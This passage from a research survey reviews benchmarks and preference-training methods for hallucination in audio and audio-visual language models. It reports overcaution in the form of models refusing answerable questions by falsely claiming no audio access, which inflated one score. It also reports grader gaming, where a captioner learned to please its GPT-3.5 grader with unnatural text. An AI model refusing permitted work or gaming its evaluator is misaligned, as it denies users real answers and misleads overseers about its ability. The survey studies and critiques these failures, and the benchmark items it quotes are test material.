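AHa-Bench sorts errors by whether they concern the meaning of speech, the properties of the sound, or a confusion of the two. Most of its questions have yes-or-no answers. A language model reduces each reply to yes, no or unknown, and the benchmark compares this with the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues tested seven open models, which had particular trouble with questions that required attention to both words and sound.

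HalluAudio is larger, with 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sound and music. Zhao and colleagues generated the questions from templates such as "Does the recording contain a '[LABEL]' sound?", filling the blank with either one of the clip's labels or something that did not match the clip. Three researchers in speech and audio processing then checked the questions and answers. Among the 14 models tested, MiMo-Audio had the best average accuracy for speech (52.8%) and music (75.8%), and Qwen2.5-Omni had the best for environmental sound (84.7%).

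Comparing accuracy on questions about sounds in the clip with accuracy on questions about randomly chosen sounds reveals the yes bias, which average scores hide. The two scores correspond roughly to perception accuracy and hallucination resistance, respectively. The last column of the table shows accuracy on questions about what a speaker says when the recording has no intelligible speech.

| Model | Sound from the clip's labels | Random sound | Words when nobody speaks intelligibly |
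|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 99.2% | 62.7% | 1.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.5% | 95.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 98.2% | not tested |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.0% | 83.7% | not tested |

Qwen2-Audio did badly on random sounds even though Alibaba had used DPO in the model's general training, so preference training does not remove a bias toward answering yes unless the preference pairs address it. Audio Flamingo 3 has the opposite problem and misses most sounds that are present.

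Ten of the 11 models tested on speech scored below 9% on the recordings without intelligible speech. The exception, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but its printed reply to one of these questions was that it had no access to the recording. It may have scored this high by refusing to answer.

Refusals also distort other scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average for speech, 16.6%, and it answered one question about overlapping voices by saying it could not access audio files. Zhao and colleagues count refusals of answerable questions as hallucinations. Such a reply is wrong and unhelpful, but it contains no claim about the sound, so this report does not count it as a hallucination.

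### Separating hallucinations from other wrong answers

In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 answers to AHa-Bench questions and 1,000 to HalluAudio questions from the same eight open models, and had people mark the unsupported claims. On both tests, the original scoring gave a much higher hallucination rate than the human annotators did. It counted answers as hallucinations when they admitted uncertainty, corrected a misleading question, or were accurate but incomplete.

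Their own test uses 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Half of the questions assume something false about the clip, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half ask for outside facts, such as who made the recording and with what microphone. A language model compares the whole answer with a written description of the clip and looks up outside facts on the web when necessary.

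On questions about the clip itself, Qwen2.5-Omni hallucinated in 56.8% of its answers about music, 50.6% about environmental sound and 37.2% about speech. All ten models exceeded 50% for both music and environmental sound, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026. Soi and colleagues suggest that speech is easier because the spoken words can contradict a question's false premise.

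Every question is designed to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The judge also works from a description of the clip, not the audio, so it may reject a true statement about a sound that the description omits. Still, the results show that a model can do well on simple questions about absent sounds, as Qwen2.5-Omni did on HalluAudio, but treat an absent sound as real when the question presupposes it.

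### Preference training with corrupted audio

Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the mDPO loss, with its answer pair, input pair and anchor, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-Audio. For the input pairs, they corrupted the recordings by silencing the whole clip, reversing it, adding random noise, silencing short intervals, or removing some frequency bands.

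They used two datasets. The first, from the 2025 DCASE sound recognition competition, contains about 9,700 multiple-choice questions. Some are about the timing of sounds ("temporal") and the rest require broader reasoning ("complex"). The rejected answer in each pair was a random wrong option. The second dataset, AH Existence, comes from *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* (2024). Each of its 10,800 clips mixes three sounds over a background, and the questions ask whether a particular sound occurs. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

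| Corruption used in training | DCASE, all | DCASE, temporal | DCASE, complex | AH Existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.0% | 39.2% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Silence | 66.7% | 43.1% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Reversal | 67.1% | 44.1% | 75.6% | 83.0% |
| Random noise | 67.4% | 43.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| Silenced intervals | 66.6% | 39.5% | 76.7% | not tested |
| Removed frequencies | 67.3% | 43.4% | 76.2% | 79.2% |
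| Reversal, noise and removed frequencies | 70.0% | 43.8% | 80.0% | not tested |

The largest gain on DCASE was 14 points, mostly from the complex questions. Accuracy on the temporal questions rose by at most five points, to 44.1%. Two leading teams in the competition, which used additional training data, reached 60.4% and 62.6% on the temporal questions. Combining the corruptions also tripled the number of training examples, so its advantage of about three points over a single corruption may come from longer training.

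A further experiment, which used silence as the corruption, shows where the gain came from. Cosgrove and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time and measured accuracy on a separate set of DCASE questions:

| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.0% |
| Full mDPO | 71.4% |
| Without the answer pair | 70.4% |
| Without the input pair | 68.9% |
| Without the anchor | 64.0% |

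The input pair is meant to make the model use the sound, but without it the model kept 12.9 points of the 15.4-point gain. Removing the anchor reduced the gain most. The anchor raises the probability of the correct answer, much as ordinary fine-tuning does, and the training questions came from the same tasks as the test questions. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from learning the tasks, such as which kinds of option tend to be right. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions would have shown how much, but Cosgrove and colleagues did not include one.

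The scores before training are identical for the validation and test questions, even for the two subsets. That would be surprising for different questions and suggests that both sets of scores come from a single measurement. If so, the gain of 14 points could be somewhat too high or too low.

The gain on AH Existence, from 55.6% to 83.0%, is larger and more relevant to hallucination. But Cosgrove and colleagues do not separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no". Qwen2-Audio rarely rejected random sounds correctly on HalluAudio, so it could have improved a great deal just by learning to answer "no" more often.

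Reversal working best here is also surprising. A reversed clip with a siren still contains a siren, so "yes" remains true, which is the false-rejected problem that Ding and colleagues described for video. Silence causes the same problem when the correct answer is "no". Both corruptions still gave large gains, which is another sign that the input pairs may not have been the main cause.

Cosgrove and colleagues cite 76.7% on AH Existence for contrastive decoding with the same model. The trained model scored 6.3 points higher, but it had been trained on this dataset, whereas contrastive decoding requires no training.

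### Pairs about order and number

The DCASE training hardly helped with timing. Chen and colleagues had earlier achieved larger gains with preference pairs about when and how often sounds occur. They started from 11,507 clips whose captions describe the timing of several sounds. For each clip, GPT-4o wrote a question, a correct answer based on the caption, and wrong answers that left out a sound, invented or mislabelled one, reversed the order, or changed a number. Volunteers picked the most convincing wrong answer as the rejected one. Chen's team trained Qwen2.5-Omni with plain DPO, without input pairs.

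| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted sound | 70.6% | 53.8% |
| Invented or mislabelled sound | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| Wrong order | 30.5% | 15.9% |
| Wrong count or duration | 69.6% | 52.6% |

Ordering errors fell by almost half, but invented and mislabelled sounds, the clearest hallucinations, fell the least. An omission is a failure of perception and makes no unsupported claim.

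The high error rates are partly due to the judge, a GPT-4o model that compares answers with the captions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which it marked "people laughing" as an error because the caption said "chuckle or chortle". This sensitivity to wording may also inflate the gains, because the chosen answers came from captions in the same collection and the trained model could have lowered its error rate by learning their vocabulary.

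That objection applies less to results on other tests. Accuracy on questions about the timing of events rose from 59.5% to 67.8% on MMAU, a general test of audio understanding, but only from 64.4% to 65.0% on a later version, MMAU-Pro. Gains across all questions ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points on four public tests.

*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) focuses on false suggestions placed in either the question or the recording. Training on its dataset, AHA-Guard, substantially reduced the share of suggestions that misled the model, reportedly without making it reject valid questions.

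### Speech recognition and generated speech

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It does not distinguish a misheard word from an invented one. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Frieske and Shi showing that the measure can miss fluent text unrelated to the recording.

*Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains a speech recogniser with both input pairs and answer pairs. The recogniser also receives four frames of video, but the method carries over directly to sound alone. The input pairs keep the correct transcript but alter the input, either by covering important words with noise or by flipping the video frames. For the answer pairs, ChatGPT rewrote the transcript with typical mistakes, such as replacing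 a word with one that sounds similar ("marble vases" for "marble bases"), mishandling the filler words of casual speech, or changing a word that the video should have made clear. The loss adds together a term for each kind of pair, as in mDPO but without the anchor.

Preference training lowered the word error rate from 10.5% to 9.3% on instructional videos like those used in training. The rate fell only slightly on two other collections, from 15.8% to 15.6% and from 59.9% to 59.2%. The preference pairs with noise over important words accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since training on them alone gave 9.4%, 15.7% and 59.2%.

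Corrupting frames by random cropping raised the error rate on the instructional videos to 12.1%, higher than with no preference training. Small random crops had been the best choice for mDPO on still images, but Wu and colleagues explain that a crop often leaves the useful part of a video frame intact.

When a model speaks, the text is fixed and the speech may depart from it. Preference pairs for Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker are therefore easy to make, because the text already contains the correct words and nobody has to judge what a recording contains. But these pairs affect only how faithfully the Talker reads the text. If the Thinker writes that a dog is barking in a silent clip, a better Talker will still read out the false sentence.

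## Hallucination between sight and sound, and the tests that measure it

A model can hallucinate a sound because its usual source is visible (video-driven audio hallucination), or something in the picture because its sound is audible (audio-driven video hallucination). Two tests from late 2024, AVHBench and The Curse of Multi-Modalities (CMM), measure both, and most later work relies on them.

### AVHBench

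Ordinary videos don't suit such a test, because most of their sounds come from something in view. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines 1,106 ordinary clips with 1,030 swapped clips, whose soundtracks come from other videos. The clips come from VALOR and AudioCaps, two collections of captioned videos, and the questions are about environmental sounds, not speech.

Kim and colleagues made the questions in two stages. In the first, an image-tagging model listed the objects in each picture, and GPT-4 combined these tags with the captions to work out which things were both visible and audible, visible but silent, or audible but out of view. In the second, fixed rules turned these lists into yes-or-no questions. People checked and corrected the results of both stages.

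| Task | Question | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-driven video hallucination | Is the object visible? | Audible and visible | Audible but out of view | 1,136 |
| Video-driven audio hallucination | Is the object making sound? | Visible and audible | Visible but silent | 2,290 |
| Matching | Do picture and sound match? | Original soundtrack | Swapped soundtrack | 1,876 |
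| Captioning | Describe what you see and hear | – | – | 1,106 |

The yes-or-no questions add up to 5,302, although the paper's introduction gives 5,816.

Suppose a swapped clip shows a man playing a guitar while the soundtrack contains only a train horn. The correct answer to "Is the guitar making sound in the audio?" is no for this clip and yes for the original video with its own soundtrack. A strength of this design is that the guitar is visible in both, so a model that relies on the picture alone gives the same answer twice and scores only 50%.

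For the yes-or-no tasks, Kim and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of yes answers. Recall is the same as perception accuracy. Because half the correct answers are yes, hallucination resistance can be calculated as twice the accuracy minus the recall. PandaGPT, the best of the six models on both hallucination tasks, had an accuracy of 61.3% and a recall of 86.6% on video-driven audio hallucination, so it rejected only 36% of the silent objects. For captions, Kim and colleagues measure overlap with a reference caption and have GPT-4 rate accuracy.

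Another model, Video-LLaMA, answered yes to almost every question. According to Kim and colleagues, neither it nor PandaGPT had any audio in its training data, so their poor results are weak evidence about models trained on audio.

Withholding the irrelevant input helped most of the models, and Mi and colleagues later found the same with newer ones. PandaGPT's accuracy on visible things rose from 58.5% to 65.0% without the sound, and its accuracy on sounds rose from 61.3% to 64.1% without the picture. These modest gains suggest that PandaGPT's main problem was weak perception or a bias towards answering yes, rather than interference between sound and picture.

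Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Video-LLaMA on 87,624 questions that the same procedure had produced from other videos, without human checks. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 79.1% on audio-driven hallucination and 76.6% on video-driven hallucination, but only to 50.8% on matching. So ordinary fine-tuning can produce large gains on AVHBench, at least for a weak model and when the training and test questions share a format. Because matching barely improved, the results suggest that the model had not learned to compare the picture with the sound.

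### CMM

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, attribute hallucination to two causes. One is over-reliance on a single modality, in which the model follows what it sees, hears or expects from language and neglects the rest. The other is learned co-occurrence, in which the model reports something because it often accompanied something else in the training data. CMM has three categories for each cause:

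| Cause | Category | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Visual dominance | Hearing hammering because a hammer is in view |
| Over-reliance | Audio dominance | Seeing lightning because thunder is audible |
| Over-reliance | Language dominance | Seeing a yellow banana when the banana is black |
| Co-occurrence | Visual-language | Seeing a phone because captions often mention people with phones |
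| Co-occurrence | Audio-language | Hearing a dog bark when it only whimpers |
| Co-occurrence | Visual-audio-language | Seeing trees because birds are audible |

Each category has 200 clips with two questions per clip, one about something present and one about something absent, for a total of 2,400 questions. Some categories use only pictures or only sound, so CMM tests more than interference between the two. Leng and colleagues report perception accuracy, the score on questions whose answer is yes, and hallucination resistance, the score on those whose answer is no.

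In one clip from the visual dominance category, a person plans a woodworking project with a hammer in sight, but the soundtrack contains only the person's voice and birdsong. A model asked whether it can hear the hammer hitting should therefore answer no. If it answers yes, it loses a point for hallucination resistance, though it gains one for perception accuracy if it also answers yes to a question about the birdsong. Over the whole category, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 165 of the 200 questions whose correct answer was yes (82.5%) but only 68 of the 200 whose correct answer was no (34.0%).

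To test the first cause, Leng and colleagues degraded the input that seemed to be misleading the model. The model became less likely to report hammering as they blurred the woodworking video, and less likely to report lightning as they added noise to a thunderstorm clip. But when they blurred a clip of someone moving a tiny skateboard with shoes on their fingers, the model became more likely to say that the shoes were on feet, presumably because it had less evidence against its language prior. Each of these experiments used a single clip.

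For the second cause, they measured how often two things appear together in captions. The score for a pair is the number of captions that mention both things, divided by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. If 100 captions mention birds, 300 mention trees and 60 mention both, the score is 60/(100 + 300), or 0.15. Across three open models, hallucinated answers tended to involve pairs with higher scores.

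The two causes are hard to separate, however. A model may "hear" the silent hammer because hammers and the sound of hammering often occurred together in its training videos, so this error may also come from learned co-occurrence. Blurring the hammer would reduce the error under either explanation. The categories are therefore best read as describing how Leng and colleagues built the questions, not why a model fails.

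All six models that took in both picture and sound had lower hallucination resistance under visual dominance than under audio dominance. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 36.5% under visual dominance and 86.5% under audio dominance. Leng and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on more visual data. But Gemini 1.5 Pro scored even lower, 14.5%, on the audio-language questions, although those clips have no picture to mislead it. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in difficulty, but poor sound recognition and a bias towards answering yes probably account for part of what CMM calls visual dominance.

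Later models do better. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on both benchmarks with the same setup, using only the visual and audio dominance categories of CMM. The table gives their accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | CMM, visual dominance | CMM, audio dominance | AVHBench, video-driven audio | AVHBench, audio-driven video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 72.3% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 76.1% |
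| OmniVinci | 81.0% | 83.8% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 70.8% | 85.3% | 73.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.5% | 70.3% | 73.0% | 80.4% |

Questions about sound are still harder than questions about the picture, except for OmniVinci on AVHBench. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni scores almost 10 points higher than the larger one on CMM overall, and other papers report different scores for the same models. Both are reasons not to read much into small differences.

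### Removing or replacing a sound

*When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AV-ConfuseBench, a small test with two parts. The first part has 73 questions about 39 videos in which several musicians play together but one instrument's sound has been removed. The model is told that some instrument is muted and then asked, for example, whether there is a cello sound.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 7 of the 73 correctly (9.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.5%. The warning did not help Qwen2.5-Omni much, which suggests visual dominance, but the evidence is limited because the correct answer is always no. A model that denied every sound would score 100%, and a model with a general bias towards yes would do badly even if the picture had no influence. AVHBench and CMM avoid this problem by including equal numbers of yes and no questions.

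In the second part, Ye and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill or thunder, and asked the models to describe the picture and the sound. A language model graded each description from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.32 for the picture but only 1.02 for the sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.66 and 2.83. A bias towards answering yes cannot explain these results, because the models had to name the sounds themselves.

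### Speech that does not fit the picture

Speech can mislead a model in ways that a bark or a siren cannot, because it can describe things that are absent or that happen at another time. For instance, a cook may explain how to roll out dough while still cutting it. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 2,405 questions about narrated cooking videos. Three tasks concern whether the speech and the picture agree in meaning, and three concern timing. In the first task, half the videos have the narration of another video, so the voice may describe boiling noodles while someone fries meat.

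| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speech describe the events shown? | 77.7% | 55.1% | 93.1% | 50% |
| Is a certain object visible? | 81.1% | 79.5% | 86.1% | 50% |
| Is a certain event visible? | 72.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 50% |
| Does the event happen while the speaker describes it? | 50.3% | 51.1% | 85.2% | 50% |
| Does it happen before, during or after the speech? | 31.5% | 30.6% | 53.9% | 33% |
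| Which action is visible during the speech? | 53.1% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 33% |

The open models did no better than chance at telling when the described event happens. Qwen3-Omni also accepted nearly any narration as a description of the video. On the first task, it accepted every matching pair, but its overall accuracy implies that it rejected only about 10% of the mismatched pairs.

Qwen3-Omni failed to relate the words to the picture, and poor speech recognition does not explain this. Its transcripts differed from those of a dedicated speech recogniser in only about 9% of words, and it could say quite accurately when someone was speaking. Adding a written transcript to the prompt made no real difference to the first task or to the first two timing tasks.

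The speech did interfere with questions that the picture alone could answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sound, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 79.5% to 84.9% on visible objects and from 74.3% to 87.1% on visible events. The rise on events should be read with some caution, because accuracy on those questions also rose, to 80.3%, when the model had the sound but no picture. (Zhang and colleagues' text calls this a drop, but their table shows a rise.) The false events combine an action from the speech with an object from the picture, or the reverse. Without the picture, the model must have been getting clues from the narration or from how plausible the event sounded.

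### Contradictions between several inputs

C³PO is the broadest of these tests, with about 3,400 examples that combine text with sound, still images and video. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) started with real recordings and had Gemini 3 Pro write questions and descriptions of further inputs. Other models turned those descriptions into speech, sounds or images. In some examples, the model has to combine facts from different inputs. In the others, called counterfactual conflicts, one input contradicts another and the model has to work out which to believe. For example, a voice might say the wind broke a vase when a ball visibly knocked it over.

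The answers are short free text, so guessing helps much less than in a yes-or-no test. The last column of the table covers only conflicts between video and sound.

| | All examples | Conflicts between video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27.8% | 12.0% |

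Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 15 points behind people, and no better than its predecessor at handling conflicts between video and sound. Google has since released newer models, including the Gemini 3.7 Flash that Soi and colleagues tested on sound, so the gap may have changed. The scores may favour Gemini somewhat, since a Gemini model wrote the questions. Qwen3-Omni judged every answer, including its own, that did not match the reference word for word.

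Accuracy depended heavily on whether something in the example helped to resolve the conflict. Across ten models, it averaged 5.5% when a voice confidently named the wrong cause of a visible event. It averaged 61.6% when the example included both a still image that could settle the matter and a spoken disclaimer, such as a remark that the ruler in view was only illustrative. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33% and 92% for the same two kinds of example, without explaining the difference.) Mukherjee and colleagues classified 86% to 95% of each model's wrong answers as cases in which it had followed one input and ignored the others. Which input it followed varied with the kind of example.

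### Which modality dominates

Researchers disagree about which input usually overrides the others. *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that text does, because the language model is much stronger than the image and sound encoders, so the whole model relies on familiar text patterns and neglects visual and audio input. Most of the work it cites for this studies models that take only text and images.

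Yan and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their three-way conflict test, eight of ten omni-modal models mostly followed the image, and all ten neglected the sound. To build the test, they took matching sets of a label, an image and a sound, and sorted them into six groups, including animals, vehicles and musical instruments. Each example takes its sentence, image and sound from three different groups. One might combine the sentence "the bird is squawking" with a picture of a guitar and the sound of an engine. The model has to choose whether the example is mainly about the bird, the guitar or the engine, and the options appear in random order.

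When given only two inputs at a time, all ten models preferred the image to the sentence, the image to the sound, and the sentence to the sound. This was true even of Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, the two that most often followed the sentence in the three-way test. For these two, adding a sound that they rarely followed was enough to shift their preference from the image to the sentence. A model's preference between two inputs can therefore depend on what other input is present.

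To find out where in the network the preference arises, Yan and colleagues trained a probe for each layer. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Let $u$ be the vector at the last token of the prompt in a given layer, scaled to length 1. The probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wu + b),$$

where the three numbers in $\hat{p}$ are its estimates of how likely the model is to choose the text, the image or the sound. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model itself unchanged. Yan and colleagues used 3,000 examples per model, 1,000 for each modality, and set aside a tenth of them for the final test.

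In the first 30% of the layers, the probes were right between 30% and 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, from about 50% to 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and fell again in the last fifth of the layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that the preference emerges in the middle to late layers. However, the probes show where a simple classifier can detect the coming choice, and earlier layers may already contain it in a more complicated form.

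The same probes can help detect hallucinations. On AVHBench questions whose answer is no, Yan and colleagues used the probe's estimate for the irrelevant inputs as a warning score. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the hallucinated answer has the higher score about three times in four, whether the question is about sound or the picture. This links the preference to real errors but does not prove that the preference causes them. It also cannot settle the dispute about text and vision, because the score for a question about sound adds the estimates for image and text together, so it is high whenever the estimate for sound is low.

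*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about causes because its experiment intervenes in the model. It tested mainly the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni on 500 clips, half of them swapped so that the sound didn't match the picture. The model's descriptions of the sound scored 60% for accuracy on ordinary clips and 23% on swapped ones. One swapped clip showed a helicopter over a city while a baby cried on the soundtrack, and the model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

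Yet the model's internal vectors for the sound contained much of what its answers left out. Selvakumar and colleagues translated these vectors into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary, and the words captured 61.4% of the sound events. When they blocked the answer from drawing on the picture in the deeper layers, descriptions of the sound in swapped clips improved by about half in relative terms. Blocking the sound did not change how well the model described the picture. So in this model, vision suppresses information about sound that is already present, and the reverse does not seem to happen.

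The same study also shows that a large share of attention on text does not mean that the text causes the false report. The words of the prompt received between 60% and 100% of the attention, depending on the layer, far more than the picture. But the model needs the question in order to answer, and blocking the picture still restored much of its ability to use the audio. Mukherjee and colleagues also found high attention to text, at about 87% to 95% in three of the four models they examined, though this figure includes the tokens that format the conversation.

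The two views are more compatible than they seem, because they use "text" to mean different things. In Yan and colleagues' test, the text is a sentence in the prompt that conflicts with the picture and the sound. Chen and colleagues mean the language prior, which can affect answers without such a sentence. The three-way test cannot measure that prior, since each possible answer has an input that supports it. A model could well favour pictures over written statements and still report a siren because the answer to questions about sirens is usually yes.

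Sun and colleagues also found direct evidence that conflict between picture and sound is only part of the problem. They gave OmniVinci the SVHalluc questions with the sound alone, the picture alone, and both. In 1,791 of the 2,405 cases, it gave the same answer all three times. Of those answers, 806 were wrong, which is about two thirds of all the errors it made with both inputs. Interference between the inputs is unlikely to explain these errors, because the model gave the same wrong answer when it had only one input. The language prior is a more likely explanation, although some of these questions require both inputs, and a model with only one of them has to guess.

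On present evidence, vision is usually the stronger influence when picture and sound disagree, and Chen and colleagues' emphasis on text is too general. The language prior is a separate source of error, and its strength seems to depend on the size of the language model. Leng and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model for images and video, and found that hallucination resistance on the language dominance questions rose from 55.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 75.5% with 72 billion. Resistance barely changed on the visual-language co-occurrence questions, from 91.5% to 93.5%. Most studies of omni-modal hallucination use models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they may overstate how much the language prior matters in the largest models.

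## The first preference datasets for sound and video together

Preference training on sound and video together began with captioning, in which a model describes a whole clip. A caption should cover what can be seen and heard, so a model can fail by inventing events or omitting them.

### Penalising missing and invented events

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, introduced video-SALMONN 2, which adds a sound encoder to a 7-billion-parameter model for images and silent video. They first fine-tuned it on captions of about 13,000 videos. It still missed and invented many events and often repeated itself, so they continued with DPO on pairs of its own captions. They made each pair in four steps:

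1. GPT-3.5 splits the video's reference caption into atomic events, which are statements about a single thing that happens.
2. The model writes two captions of the video.
3. GPT-3.5 compares each caption with the list and counts missing and hallucinated events. An event counts as hallucinated if the caption describes it wrongly or if it is not on the list.
4. The caption with the lower total becomes the chosen answer, provided the gap is large enough. In most rounds this meant at least 20 percentage points.

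Both counts are divided by the number of events on the list. Suppose the list has 20 events, and a caption omits two, gets one wrong and adds two that are not on the list. Its missing rate is 10%, its hallucination rate 15% and its total error rate 25%. A caption that mentions only eight events, all correctly, has no hallucinations but a total error rate of 60%. The model therefore cannot score well just by describing less, as models trained on still images sometimes did. However, a true detail counts as a hallucination if the reference caption omits it.

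In ordinary DPO, the preference pairs and the reference model stay the same throughout training. Tang and colleagues found that progress stopped after about 1,000 steps, which they attributed to the growing gap between the model and its reference. They therefore trained in rounds. At the start of each round, the current model became the new reference and wrote new captions. This also kept the answers on-policy, which Yang and colleagues later credited for the success of RLAIF-V on still images.

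After several rounds, the model began to write unnatural text. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues added ordinary fine-tuning on the reference captions, written here as $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guided}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The plus sign before λ in their papers is presumably a misprint, because minimising the loss with that sign would make the reference captions less likely.

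The extra term only delayed the problem. The share of unnatural captions stayed below 3% for six rounds, then jumped to 12% in the seventh. Some captions contained stray headings such as "# Audio:". The error rates sometimes stayed low even so, which means the model had learned to score well with GPT-3.5 in ways a human reader would not like. Tang and colleagues therefore had the six-round model caption many more videos, discarded the unnatural captions and used the remaining 180,000 to fine-tune an earlier copy of the model. They then ran one more round of guided DPO.

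In *video-SALMONN 2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the six rounds with a better base model but without the final retraining on 180,000 captions. The table shows error rates on their test of 483 videos.

| Model | Missing | Hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.8% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 26.3% | 21.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 16.5% | 38.3% |
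| 2024 version, before DPO | 26.7% | 26.9% | 53.6% |
| 2024 version, final | 6.9% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| 2025 version, base model without sound | 23.3% | 27.4% | 50.7% |
| 2025 version, final | 10.0% | 12.9% | 22.9% |

VideoLLaMA 2 hallucinated little because its captions were short. In both versions of video-SALMONN 2, the rates of missing and hallucinated events both fell. The 2025 version's 28-point improvement somewhat overstates the effect of DPO, because its base model could not process sound. In the 2024 version, adding sound and ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the total rate of missing and hallucinated events from 59.7% to 53.6% before DPO.

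GPT-3.5 both selected the training pairs and graded the test, so the model may have learned what GPT-3.5 tends to favour. A separate check supports at least part of the gain. GPT-4o answered questions about videos using only their captions, and was right 65.9% of the time with captions from video-SALMONN 2 and 52.7% with captions from Qwen2.5-Omni. This test measures completeness better than hallucination, since an invented detail can lower the score only if a question concerns it.

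Although the model's captions improved, its accuracy fell slightly on two tests of question answering about the picture, from 83.6% to 83.0% and from 69.2% to 68.0%. The caption results are therefore a poor predictor of how the model would do on AVHBench or CMM.

The project page for *video-SALMONN 2*, a captioning model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, lists new versions from September 2026 with up to 32 billion parameters. *AVoCaDO* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), also on captioning, used reward functions for timing and dialogue instead of preference pairs.

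### A separate rejected caption for each kind of error

If captions for a clip with both picture and sound are compared by total error rate, the rejected caption may be worse only in its description of the picture, and a model then learns nothing about sound from the pair. In October 2026, Zhao, Shen and colleagues addressed this problem with a captioner described in *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset*. They needed detailed captions for 100,000 short clips to train a video generator. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on about 10,000 clips captioned by other models, then had it write 20 captions for each clip in a smaller set.

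Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the best of the 20 captions and three bad ones: the one with the worst visual errors, the one with the worst errors about sound, and the one with the worst errors in matching sound to picture or in the order of events. Each bad caption formed an answer pair with the best one. The 3,781 clips yielded 11,341 pairs, which Zhao and colleagues used for plain DPO.

Nearly every clip thus supplies a pair chosen for its errors about sound. But the two captions also differ in many other ways, and the DPO loss does not identify which difference decided the choice. At this stage, Gemini compared the captions with a reference text that Gemini 3.1 and other models had written, not with the clips themselves. If the reference mentions a sound that never occurred, the captioner may learn to mention it too. Zhao and colleagues' experiments compare video generators, not the captioner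 before and after DPO, so it is unclear how much the captioner's hallucinations fell.

### How OmniDPO made its pairs

OmniDPO appeared in August 2025 and at the AAAI conference in 2026. Chen and colleagues call it and its dataset the first of their kind designed to reduce omni-modal hallucination, which is true only in a narrow sense. Tang and colleagues had used preference pairs to reduce invented events in an audio-visual model ten months earlier. Wu and colleagues had altered both sound and video frames to make input pairs for speech recognition. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN-o1*, had used a form of DPO to improve an audio-visual model's reasoning. OmniDPO was new in applying input pairs for both picture and sound to general omni-modal models and testing those models for cross-modal hallucination.

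The clips come from MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos from 2016. One of them shows a band, and it goes through the following steps:

1. Chen and colleagues check that the clip has a soundtrack.
2. Qwen2-Audio-7B describes the soundtrack as music and singing.
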